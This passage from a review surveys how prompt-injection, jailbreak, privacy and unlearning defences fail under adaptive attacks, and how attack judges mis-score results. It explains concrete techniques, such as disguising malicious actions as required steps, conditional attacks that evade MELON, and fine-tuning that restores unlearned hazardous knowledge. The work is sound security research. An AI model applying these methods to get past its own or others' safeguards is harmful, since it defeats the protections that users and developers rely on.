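| None (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | 0% | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 62% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
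| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | 0% | 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues give some of these figures in more than one place, and the versions differ. For the AgentDojo defences, the table uses their detailed results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. For the other four, the "weak" column figures come from the summary chart, as transcribed by Willison (2025) in his blog series *Prompt injection*. The chart shows 0% for Model Armor under static attack, but the detailed results show 28%. It also shows 99% for RPO under adaptive attack, but the text gives 98%. The paper that introduced MetaSecAlign gives 2% rather than 5%.

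Prompting defences add text to the model's prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate the user's instructions from outside material, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. Both are based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. But one effective attack technique was to present the malicious action as a step the assistant had to complete first, such as a credential check before posting a message. Emphasising the user's task does not help against this, because the malicious action appears to be part of that task.

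Robust prompt optimisation (RPO) targets jailbreaks by using gradients to find text that makes the model refuse a collection of known attacks. One attack that beat it presented a harmful request as research for a spy thriller. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these three defences and those that worked without them.

Training defences build resistance into the model. StruQ and MetaSecAlign use examples of injected instructions to train the model to ignore them, while Circuit Breakers interferes with the internal activity that precedes harmful answers. The attacker model usually beat StruQ by writing text that looked like a message from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues compare these defences to early adversarial training on images. That training used ready-made adversarial examples and soon failed against new ones, unlike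 the later version, which survived re-testing.

A filter is a separate model that reads the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it classes as an attack, so developers can add one without changing the main model. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are all small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial Google product whose design is not public. An attacker has to fool the filter and the main model together, as Carlini and Wagner did with image detectors in 2017. The attacks that got past these filters often read like ordinary office notes, such as a company policy requiring staff to delete a tracking file whenever a meeting moves. A filter that blocked such sentences would also block a lot of real email.

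Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret word and asks it to repeat the word while ignoring the text that follows. If that text contains an injection strong enough to divert the model, the model should fail to repeat the word, and the system flags the text. The attack that beat this defence avoided openly changing the task by making the assigned task part of its own. Where the model was assigned to judge a text's sentiment, the attack made that judgement a step in deciding whether the text was spam. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would.

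MELON runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a harmless instruction to summarise the material that the agent has read. If the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction to send it cannot have come from the user, so MELON treats the material as an injection. With Meta's Llama 3.3, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON. After Nasr and colleagues gave it the MELON paper and implementation, it soon found a conditional attack, which asks for the malicious action during the user's task and for a plain summary otherwise. The success rate rose to 95%. The attacker needed to know that MELON used a summary instruction, but not its exact wording.

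### Overfitting to known attacks

A defence overfits when it learns to recognise the attacks its designers collected instead of whatever makes attacks work in general. In most of machine learning, overfitting somewhat reduces accuracy on new cases, but it does much more harm in security because attackers look for cases the designers did not collect.

MetaSecAlign shows the effect most clearly, because it is a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training against injections that follow a template. AgentDojo's standard attack is also a template, which presents the injected instruction as important. It succeeded 35% of the time on plain Llama 3.3 and only 5% on MetaSecAlign. The search attack succeeded 100% of the time on plain Llama 3.3 and 96% on MetaSecAlign. The extra training raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37, but this is far less protection than one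 would expect from the static results.

A static test can also make a defence look effective when the underlying model already resists the attack. The standard AgentDojo attack never succeeded against OpenAI's undefended GPT-5 Mini, so any defence added to the model would have scored perfectly on this test. The search attack succeeded against the same undefended model on 75% of tasks.

Nasr and colleagues go further and write that defences reporting near-zero success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break, but their own Gemini results point the other way. Of the seven defences they added to Gemini, only PIGuard and MELON had a 0% attack success rate in the static test, and the search attack beat these two least often. The static test also correctly indicated that Spotlighting was weak, since adding it lowered the success rate only from 30% to 28%. On this small sample,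 the static test ranked the defences roughly correctly, but its estimates of how much protection they gave were badly wrong.

PIGuard did relatively well, but it also blocked a lot of legitimate work. The next table shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence, and how often the search attack succeeded on two models.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) | Search success (Gemini) | Search success (GPT-5 Mini) |
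|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 89% | 71% |

With PIGuard or Protect AI in place, the agent finished barely half as many tasks as before. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even their small advantage if someone tuned them to produce an acceptable number of false alarms. They also write that all the filters do substantial harm to ordinary work, but PromptGuard did hardly any, though it also did little to stop the search attack.

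### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition in which more than 500 entrants attempted 40 challenges for $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired an ordinary AgentDojo task with a malicious goal. Entrants wrote text that the agent would encounter during the task, then watched its reasoning and actions. They did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so entrants kept shortening attacks that already worked.

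Every challenge was beaten by at least one entrant. The entrants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. The success rates per submission are much harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. The rate depends heavily on who was submitting, since novices and people who resubmit the same text lower it, while winners refining a working attack raise it. Five of the published rates are 0.0%, which is consistent with every challenge having been beaten only if fewer than one in 2,000 submissions succeeded and the rates were rounded down.

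The direct comparison between people and the search attack covers 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, defence and model. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and at least one person succeeded in each. Hundreds of people could try a scenario, while the search had a single run of up to 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues believe that several independent runs would have done significantly better because the results vary so much from run to run.

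Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, which beat the other two people. The program was therefore roughly as good as one committed attacker, although people put more effort into some scenarios than others. A public product faces many attackers, so the 100% figure is more relevant to its developer.

The search also seems to have used only known strategies, which were enough to defeat most of the defences. They included encodings, other languages, fake system logs and text disguised as computer code, and Nasr and colleagues noticed none that had not already appeared in the literature or on the internet.

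### How far the results reach

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. One working attack is enough to show that a defence can be broken, but the success rates cannot be used to rank the defences. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 71% against PIGuard, but the attackers and their goals differed, and Nasr and colleagues warn against such comparisons. They also selected the twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques, so the results do not estimate the failure rate among published defences in general.

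The search attack needed few queries when it succeeded, which weakens the objection that the attackers had a large computing budget. Among successful scenarios, the median was 14 queries against Gemini with Spotlighting, few enough for a person to type by hand. The highest median for any combination was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Reinforcement learning does take a lot of computing, since it means training a model.

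A better objection is that the search attack on the filters received each filter's confidence score, which a company could easily hide from its users. The competition partly addresses this, because its entrants saw only the agent's actions and still produced 123 successful injections against filters in the strictest setting.

The results for GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided than the headline result. Adding Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success on that model from 75% to 47%, which seems inconsistent with Nasr and colleagues' statement that prompting defences offer no improvement over the undefended model. They believe that a bigger budget, such as several parallel searches, would raise success against GPT-5 Mini to the level of the other models. That is plausible given how much the runs vary, but they did not test it. Changing the underlying model from Gemini to GPT-5 Mini also reduced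 attack success by more than most of the defences did on Gemini.

The AgentDojo results come from 80 combinations of user task and malicious goal. The testers excluded banking tasks, which they considered less realistic for present-day agents. They also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside material, because an injection cannot change such a plan in most of the chosen scenarios. The twelve breaks therefore provide little evidence about that approach, which limits what an agent can do instead of trying to recognise attacks.

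The re-test has since been peer reviewed and is on the 2026 programme of USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference. Nasr and colleagues hope better testing will lead to reliable defences. Willison, who has written about prompt injection since 2022, does not expect any soon, given how completely the twelve re-tested defences failed.

### Circuit Breakers

Circuit Breakers had already failed one outside test, in 2024. The defence trains a model to divert the internal activity that would lead to a harmful answer before the answer appears. According to *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), its designers had tested it against jailbreaks and other attacks, including ones that write the opening of the model's answer, manipulate its internal activity, or manipulate its input embeddings.

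A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Someone who has the model's parameters can use gradients to adjust these numbers directly instead of changing the words, as with the pixels of a picture. The defence's designers tested it with an attack of this type and put no limit on the size of the adjustments, but the attack succeeded only 15.7% of the time on a defended Mistral model and 9.6% on a defended Llama 3. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found this suspicious because earlier work on other kinds of model suggested that an unlimited attack should always succeed.

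They made three changes to the designers' attack. They replaced its optimiser, which was very sensitive to step size, with one that uses only the sign of the gradient. They also started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of x's, because the model tended to produce more x's after the first few words of its answer. These two changes raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3 without extra computation. Finally, they collected 20 answers per request during each attack instead of one, and the success rate reached 100% on both models.

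The last step also changed the definition of success, from a harmful answer in a single try to at least one in 20 tries. This is reasonable, because an attacker can discard the useless answers, but it means that the rise in the success rate from about 10% to 100% overstates how much the attack improved. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 answers that the automatic judge had marked as harmful and found one error. They found three errors among 20 answers it had marked as harmless, so the judge probably did not inflate the result.

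Schwinn and Geisler's attack also succeeded every time on three models without Circuit Breakers. They caution that it is unrealistic against closed commercial models, whose users can send only text, but a real threat to models that anyone can download. For closed models, they recommend it as a sanity check on the evaluation. The later re-test by Nasr and colleagues removed most of the doubt about realism, because their attacker wrote ordinary text and still succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench. The attacker did, however, use the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words, which some commercial products do not reveal.

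The two sides seem to have been on good terms. The designers had released their code and trained models, which made re-testing much easier, and Schwinn and Geisler thank them for helping with the evaluation.

### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield also watches the model's internal activity, but it looks for signs of a jailbreak in the prompt. At each layer, the network represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. JBShield's designers computed one direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and another that separates jailbreaks from the same harmful requests in plain form. A new prompt gets a "toxic" score s₁ and a "jailbreak" score s₂, according to how well it lines up with each direction. JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds:

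s₁ ≥ T₁ and s₂ ≥ T₂

An attacker therefore has to lower only one of them. The designers had tried an adaptive attack based on GCG and reported that it never succeeded on Llama 3. Derya and Sunar (2026) note in *Revisiting JBShield* that the designers neither described this attack's objective in detail nor released its code. Derya and Sunar built their own attack in three stages, each time adding a string of tokens to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench.

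They first searched for strings that made the model less inclined to refuse. JBShield caught nearly all of these, and only 6.1% both avoided detection and produced a harmful answer. They then tried to lower the detector's scores. Lowering the jailbreak score was easy but produced no harmful answers, while lowering the toxic score produced them 50% of the time. The final attack lowered both the toxic score and the model's inclination to refuse, and it succeeded 53.4% of the time. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every string, but JBShield flags a prompt only if the toxic score is high too.

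These percentages exclude requests for which the search failed to produce a string. The final attack produced 88 strings and the attack on the toxic score alone produced 94, so both succeeded on 47 of the original 100 requests. This weakens the evidence that combining the two aims helps, at least in this setting. JBShield's 0% is clearly wrong for either attack. Derya and Sunar also rebuilt the detector with 10 to 50 example prompts of each kind, and the final attack succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time. JBShield has a second component that alters the model's internal activity to steer it towards a safe answer. With that component active, the attack still worked 30.7% of the time in the main setting.

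Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. They had noticed that their attack disguised a prompt at the layer it targeted, but that the prompt looked harmful again further on in the network. RTV therefore measures how strongly a prompt lines up with the direction associated with refusal at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It compares these with two groups of ordinary prompts, one harmless and one harmful, and computes

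M(x) = the smaller of d₊(x) and d₋(x)

where d₊ is the distance to the harmless group and d₋ the distance to the harmful group, both adjusted for how much each group normally varies. RTV flags a prompt whose M exceeds a threshold, because it resembles neither group. An openly harmful prompt passes, and RTV leaves the model to refuse it. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts by mistake, RTV caught all 164 of the strings that had been made to beat JBShield. At 1% it caught 81%.

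That test used an attack designed for a different defence. Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV adaptively, with full knowledge of its 15 measurements and its threshold. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's two aims, since making the model less likely to refuse tends to make the prompt look less like a harmless one. The search stopped after 600 steps, and most attempts came close to that limit. A longer search might not help much, though, because successful attempts took only 181 steps on average.

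Other choices may also have weakened the attack. Derya and Sunar tried five weights for the part of the objective that evades RTV, and the smallest worked best, but they did not try smaller ones. In both of their adaptive attacks, they tried to make prompts resemble the harmless group, although RTV also lets through prompts that resemble the harmful group. These two attacks could only add a string of tokens to the request, and all the tests of RTV used one model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The tests don't show whether RTV would withstand the embedding attacks that have beaten similar detectors.

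RTV also has trouble with attacks that predate it. It missed 42% of the prompts produced by PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite a harmful request in natural-sounding language. JBShield missed 23%. The model may still refuse a prompt that RTV misses, but a user who wanted to get past RTV would probably start with PAIR rather than the attack behind the 7% figure.

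## Why do authors' own tests err in the defence's favour?

Authors' tests tend to overstate a defence's robustness because they can miss real attacks but cannot find nonexistent ones. This happens even when the authors are honest. Habits and incentives probably add to the overstatement, although the evidence for this is weaker.

### An error that runs one way

True failure is a maximum over all permitted attacks: a defence fails on an input x if anything in S(x), the set of versions that the threat model permits, breaks it. Let T(x) be the versions that the testers tried. Let b(x′) be 1 if x′ breaks the defence and 0 if it does not. Since T(x) is only part of S(x),

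max over T(x) of b(x′) ≤ max over S(x) of b(x′)

and averaging both sides over the test inputs gives

measured failure rate ≤ true failure rate.

Measured robust accuracy is therefore never below true robust accuracy on the inputs tested. This assumes that the testers score the results correctly, since scoring errors can raise or lower the measured figure. It also assumes that they stay within the threat model, which Zhang and colleagues at first did not.

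A larger sample reduces most sampling errors, but not the error that comes from using a weak attack. Running the same attack on ten times as many pictures gives a more precise estimate of how often the defence stops that attack, but this still overstates how well the defence would resist a stronger one.

*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a two-label classifier with an evaluated risk of 0, the best possible, and a true risk of 1, the worst possible. Gradient masking is one source of such gaps, but they can also arise when the gradients are sound. The predicted label changes from right to wrong in a jump, with no slope for an attack to follow, so the attack increases a smooth loss instead, usually −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

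Suppose the correct label is "cat" and the threat model permits only two altered versions of the picture:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Cost | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.92 | Cat |
| Version B | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.80 | Dog |

An attack that maximises the cost perfectly will choose version A and fail, although version B would have fooled the network. Trying to raise each wrong label in turn would have found version B. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that researchers could have predicted this kind of overestimate of robustness without running any experiments. The cost is an upper bound on the classification error, and raising an upper bound need not raise the error itself.

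### Three attacks on a hundred pictures

Testers can also overstate robustness by reporting only the best single attack. Suppose they run three attacks on the same 100 pictures and each attack breaks 40. Each breaks 10 pictures that neither of the others breaks, and shares 15 with each of the others. That makes 30 pictures broken by one attack and 45 broken by two, or 75 in all. The best single attack gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but an attacker can try all three on every picture, and the classifier withstands all three on only 25%.

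If r(a, x) is 1 when the network withstands attack a on picture x and 0 otherwise, the two figures are

best single attack: min over a of [ mean over x of r(a, x) ] = 60%

worst result per input: mean over x of [ min over a of r(a, x) ] = 25%

The per-input figure is never the higher of the two. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting it, though they note that the figure for the strongest single attack is often close to it, so the example is rather extreme. Per-input figures also make defences easier to compare. If one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y, the separate results do not show which is stronger, especially when one of the attacks is weak.

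Testers don't know in advance which attack will be strongest, and choosing a weak one can make a defence look much more robust than it is. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared several attacks on handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The paper's own attack never gave a robust accuracy more than 5.0 points above the lowest that any rival found. Every rival overestimated robust accuracy by at least 50.4 points in at least one case. The attack's inventors ran the comparison and had an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't affect whether the adversarial examples they found fool the network.

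### Why authors stop searching

When an attack fails, either the defence works or the attack contains a mistake. In both cases the defence's measured failure rate is low, which is the result its authors hoped for. Carlini and colleagues write that attacks very often fail only because the tester made a correctable error in applying them. They add that people who have worked on a defence for a long time can easily assume it is robust, particularly once the standard attacks have failed.

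Authors probably check more carefully for mistakes that make their defence look weak. For example, the error in Zhang and colleagues' attack on "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" was found by one of that paper's own authors. Mistakes that make a defence look strong are more likely to remain until an outsider looks for them.

The way researchers develop defences can have the same effect without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a defence, each with a true robust accuracy of 20%. The team's attack happens to work badly on one version, giving a measured accuracy of 60%, so the team will develop that version further and publish it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe a related problem in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The usual attacks measure a substitute for the true risk, and a model may improve on the substitute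 alone. Uesato and colleagues adapted gradient-free search methods into attacks and reduced the accuracy of several recent defences to near zero.

The risk is greater when authors use a known attack both to train a defence and to test it. Carlini and colleagues warn that this is likely to overestimate robustness even if the attack was the strongest known, because it may no longer be the strongest against a defence tuned to resist it. The same problem occurs in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of some training data from a trained model. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) reports that some unlearning methods are designed to minimise the scores researchers use to judge them.

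Re-testers have documented the technical mistakes well, finding them in code and publishing attacks that work once the mistakes are fixed. The role of motivation is less clear. Most of the authors whose defences Tramèr and colleagues re-tested had tried to break them with adaptive attacks, but whether they worked as hard on the attacks as on the defences is conjecture.

The evidence on peer review has a similar gap. The ICLR 2018 defences and the thirteen re-tested in 2020 had all passed review at leading conferences. A common and plausible explanation is that reviewers reward low failure rates and seldom attack a defence themselves, but Carlini and colleagues offer no data on reviewers' behaviour. Lack of time would explain the acceptances just as well. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the ICLR defences as evaluating them, and few reviewers could do that while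 judging several other papers.

Correction after publication was also rare. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that about ten papers proposed defences for every one that re-evaluated them. They also had to remind researchers that if a later attack cuts a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, new papers should compare their results with the 80% figure.

### Privacy defences

Privacy researchers have run into the same problem with membership inference, an attack meant to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' scans, a successful attack could reveal that someone had been a patient there. The worst case here is the most successful attack on the most exposed person, so an average over all patients will hide a defence's failure to protect a few of them.

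*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined five defences that have no mathematical guarantee and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage. The paper attributes this to weak attacks and a failure to measure leakage for the most vulnerable examples. The earlier evaluations had also avoided comparison with practical versions of differential privacy, which does offer a guarantee. The standard method for differential privacy is DP-SGD, which limits each training example's influence on the model and adds random noise.

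The criticism has been slow to change practice. More than a year later, *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) proposed several defences without formal guarantees. It left a more informative measure to future work, namely the share of training examples that an attack identifies while raising few false alarms.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that defences against model inversion are still commonly tested with fixed attacks. In model inversion, an attacker who has a face-recognition model uses its gradients to steer an image generator towards a recognisable portrait of a person in the training data. Smith and colleagues kept the same generator and models, and changed only the standard attack's loss function and its step size, which they made ten times larger. They tested nine defences, an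 undefended model and three models trained with ordinary techniques, using two network designs and two collections of faces. The table shows how often a separate classifier recognised the target in the reconstructed picture, for some of the models trained on FaceScrub.

| Model | Standard attack | Strongest of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
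| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

NegLS suppresses the gradients that the attack needs. One of the new costs counters this by aiming for slightly more than full confidence in the target. With C people to choose from, the slope of the cost with respect to the target's score is

p − (1.05 − 0.05/C)

where p is the model's confidence in the target. Under the ordinary cost the slope is p − 1, which shrinks to nothing as p approaches 1. Under the new one a slope of about −0.05 remains, and the attack can keep improving the portrait.

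The two defences with the lowest leakage under the standard attack had the largest proportional increases, as we would expect if researchers had been selecting defences on which the standard attack fails. Part of this difference is arithmetic, though, because leakage from the undefended model could not have risen by more than about a fifth. There were also exceptions in the other collection, CelebA, where leakage from a defence called RoLSS rose only from 4.6% to 7.2%, and from its variant RoLSS-SSF only from 3.9% to 4.5%. But these two models recognised just 53.7% and 42.8% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 84.5% for the undefended model, so their leakage may have been low because they had learned little.

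Adapting an attack to the defence sometimes makes a smaller difference. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) examines attacks that infer what was in a language model's training data from its list of tokens. It measures them by AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so 0.5 means guessing. Removing the most revealing tokens reduced the AUC to 0.548 for an attacker who ignored the defence. An attacker who adapted to it reached 0.694, which is well above chance but far from certain identification.

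Some authors now attack their own privacy defences more seriously. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) added a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious examples during training. They tested it with canaries, which are examples, often mislabelled, planted to see whether the model memorises them. They used every relevant type they knew of, then designed more specifically to beat the filter. Measured leakage fell in all these tests, sometimes to almost nothing.

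Modi and colleagues do not conclude that the true leakage is that low. DP-SGD satisfies differential privacy, which means that for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set of outcomes E,

Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ

where A is the training procedure and δ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε means that one example can change the result less. The proof gives an upper limit on ε, an attack gives a lower one, and the true value lies somewhere between. The filter left the upper limit where it was. Modi and colleagues accordingly call the lower limit a "moving target" that new attacks can raise, and say that either their method is more private than the theory can show or the existing attacks have a blind spot.

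### Unlearning

Developers of language models have tried to remove hazardous knowledge through unlearning. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) tested two such methods, RMU and NPO, alongside ordinary safety training. One test involved trying to read answers from the model's intermediate layers. With RMU, accuracy was close to chance at every layer, and a tester who stopped there might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

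Further training on five examples of the removed material restored RMU almost to its original performance. Five examples are far too few to teach a model a whole field, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. Training on unrelated material also undid much of the unlearning. Both attacks require retraining the model, so they are most relevant to models that anyone can download. But the study also found strings of text that, when placed before a question, brought back hazardous answers without retraining.

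Later work on unlearning reached a similar conclusion with different tests. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) re-evaluated several leading methods at a larger scale and found that they left much of the information in the models' internal representations. Earlier evaluators had looked mainly at the models' outputs and had usually picked the categories to forget at random. The paper proposes a harder test, in which the forgotten categories resemble those in the model's later tasks.

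### Selection, and defences that held up

Some re-testers may choose defences that look weak. A re-test that confirms the original figure may also be harder to publish, though this is as speculative as the claims about reviewers. Either effect would exaggerate how often defences fail. Selection cannot explain why the figures fell at all, because adding an outsider's attacks to the authors' own can only lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. For the same reason, a small fall is unremarkable, so the size of the fall is what matters.

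DP-SGD held up well in two recent tests. *DIME* (2026) trained image generators on 1,000 face images and ran five membership attacks on them, including a new one that was clearly the strongest against the undefended model. With DP-SGD, AUC stayed between 48.1% and 52.9% for every attack at all three privacy settings. In *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026), four other attacks also performed close to random guessing once the noise was high enough to bring ε down to between 6 and 9.

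These results are better than the proofs guarantee. At ε = 6, the guarantee allows some outcome to be about 400 times as likely with a person's record as without it. *DIME* calls DP-SGD a "complete defense", a stronger claim than five attacks can establish. Modi and colleagues cite audits that planted canaries in DP-SGD's training data and measured leakage within about 30% of the proven limit. The protection also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where models without privacy protection exceed 99%, Modi and colleagues report a best accuracy of only 60% at ε ≈ 1, and getting above 80% required ε ≈ 8.

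Privacy tests can also exaggerate the practical danger. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, reviewed representative attacks and judged them weak threats under realistic conditions. They argue that relying on such attacks to measure privacy leads developers to adopt stronger defences than they need, which reduces accuracy. This is compatible with the inequality above, which compares measured with true failure under one threat model. If that threat model gives the attacker more knowledge or access than real attackers have, a test can understate failure under it and still overstate the risk to the people whose data was used for training.

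## How can the scoring of attacks mislead?

When testers attack an image classifier, a program can check whether the attack worked by comparing the network's label with the correct one. A language model's answer has no correct label, so a judge has to decide whether the answer breaks the developer's rules. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule such as a search for a set phrase, or another model. Most published success rates come from model judges, because paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive. A judge's mistakes can make a defence look better or worse than it is, whereas a weak attack can only make it look better.

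### What judge errors do to a success rate

Suppose 2% of the attacks on a defence truly succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 10% of the failures as successes. Out of 1,000 attacks, 20 succeed and the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 failures. The tester counts 116 successes and reports a success rate of 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate.

In general, if p is the true success rate, s the share of successes that the judge catches and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

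m = s·p + f·(1 − p)

A tester who knows s and f can work backwards:

p = (m − f) / (s − f) = (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02

When real successes are rare, a small error in the judge's assumed error rate can noticeably distort this correction. If the judge wrongly flags 11% of failed attacks as successes but the tester assumes 10%, the corrected success rate comes out at 3.2% instead of 2%.

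The same judge makes a bad defence look better than it is. If 90% of attacks succeed, the measured success rate is 82%. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true rate is 50%. The measured rate is too high below that point and too low above it.

Real judges have errors of about this size, though the balance between false alarms and misses varies. *ATTCK-R* (2026) estimated from 300 human-labelled conversations that its judge wrongly flagged about 12% of failed attacks as successes and missed about 15% of successful ones. The judge behind the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 examples, but it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. It rarely flagged a failed attack as a success, so its errors made the models look safer.

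*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges on the same 596 human-labelled answers. A classifier trained for the job found 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Together, these figures mean that it counted about 17% too many successful attacks. Three general-purpose chat models, instructed to grade the answers, found between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. The worst of them would have reported less than a tenth of the true success rate. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer, without changing the rest, reversed these chat models' verdicts between 39% and 88% of the time, so a model that refuses and then complies could be scored as safe.

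An automated judge can make one model look more robust than another simply because it makes more errors on one of them. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, re-analysed a comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to an automated judge, o1 handled 87.5% of them safely and Claude 78.9% (these figures are approximate because Beyer and colleagues measured them from a chart). If the two models were equally robust, a gap that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. A human check of the answers gave 92% for o1 and 90% for Claude, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The judge's scores were too low by 11.1 points for Claude and 4.5 points for o1.

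Judges also differ in what they count as success. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on 5.27 million answers, and the success rates differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models. Some of the gap arises because one of the judges, StrongREJECT, defines a jailbreak more strictly. The gap was large for some attacks and models and small for others, so it distorts comparisons more than an equal reduction in every rate would. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partial successes as successes, which is defensible, but readers need to know this before comparing its results with those of other studies.

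Judging is easier when success is a recorded action, such as an agent sending an email. In *SynChain* (2026), reviewers who did not know the automated judge's verdicts agreed with it on 96 of 100 logs of agents under attack. All four disagreements were false alarms. Human review is still useful in such cases. In the competition Nasr and colleagues ran, the software sometimes misjudged whether an injection had worked, and human judges ruled on the appeals.

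### Judges on unfamiliar answers

Developers of judges usually validate them by comparing their verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of examples. Attacks produce stranger text than those examples contain, and models differ in style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether judges remain accurate under these changes. It ran five attacks on four downloadable models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and collected 6,642 human labels for the answers. The labels ranged from 1 for a plain refusal to 5 for full compliance, and scores of 3 and above counted as harmful. Labellers rated the model's willingness to comply, so instructions that would not work in practice could still count as harmful.

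The researchers next gave four automated judges a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. HarmBench's own classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1's answers to undisguised requests and on 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for a "harmful" verdict did not help much. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

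The coin flip in the paper's title describes how judges performed on answers that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged. To save effort, the researchers had people label only those answers. Every harmless answer in the sample was therefore one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, and the sample left out the ordinary refusals that any judge would recognise. Judges would do much better on everything a model writes. The audit still fairly tests whether a second judge can identify StrongREJECT's false alarms, but it cannot show how many successful attacks StrongREJECT missed. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones but gives the percentages the other way round. If the counts are right, nearly four in five flagged answers were false alarms.

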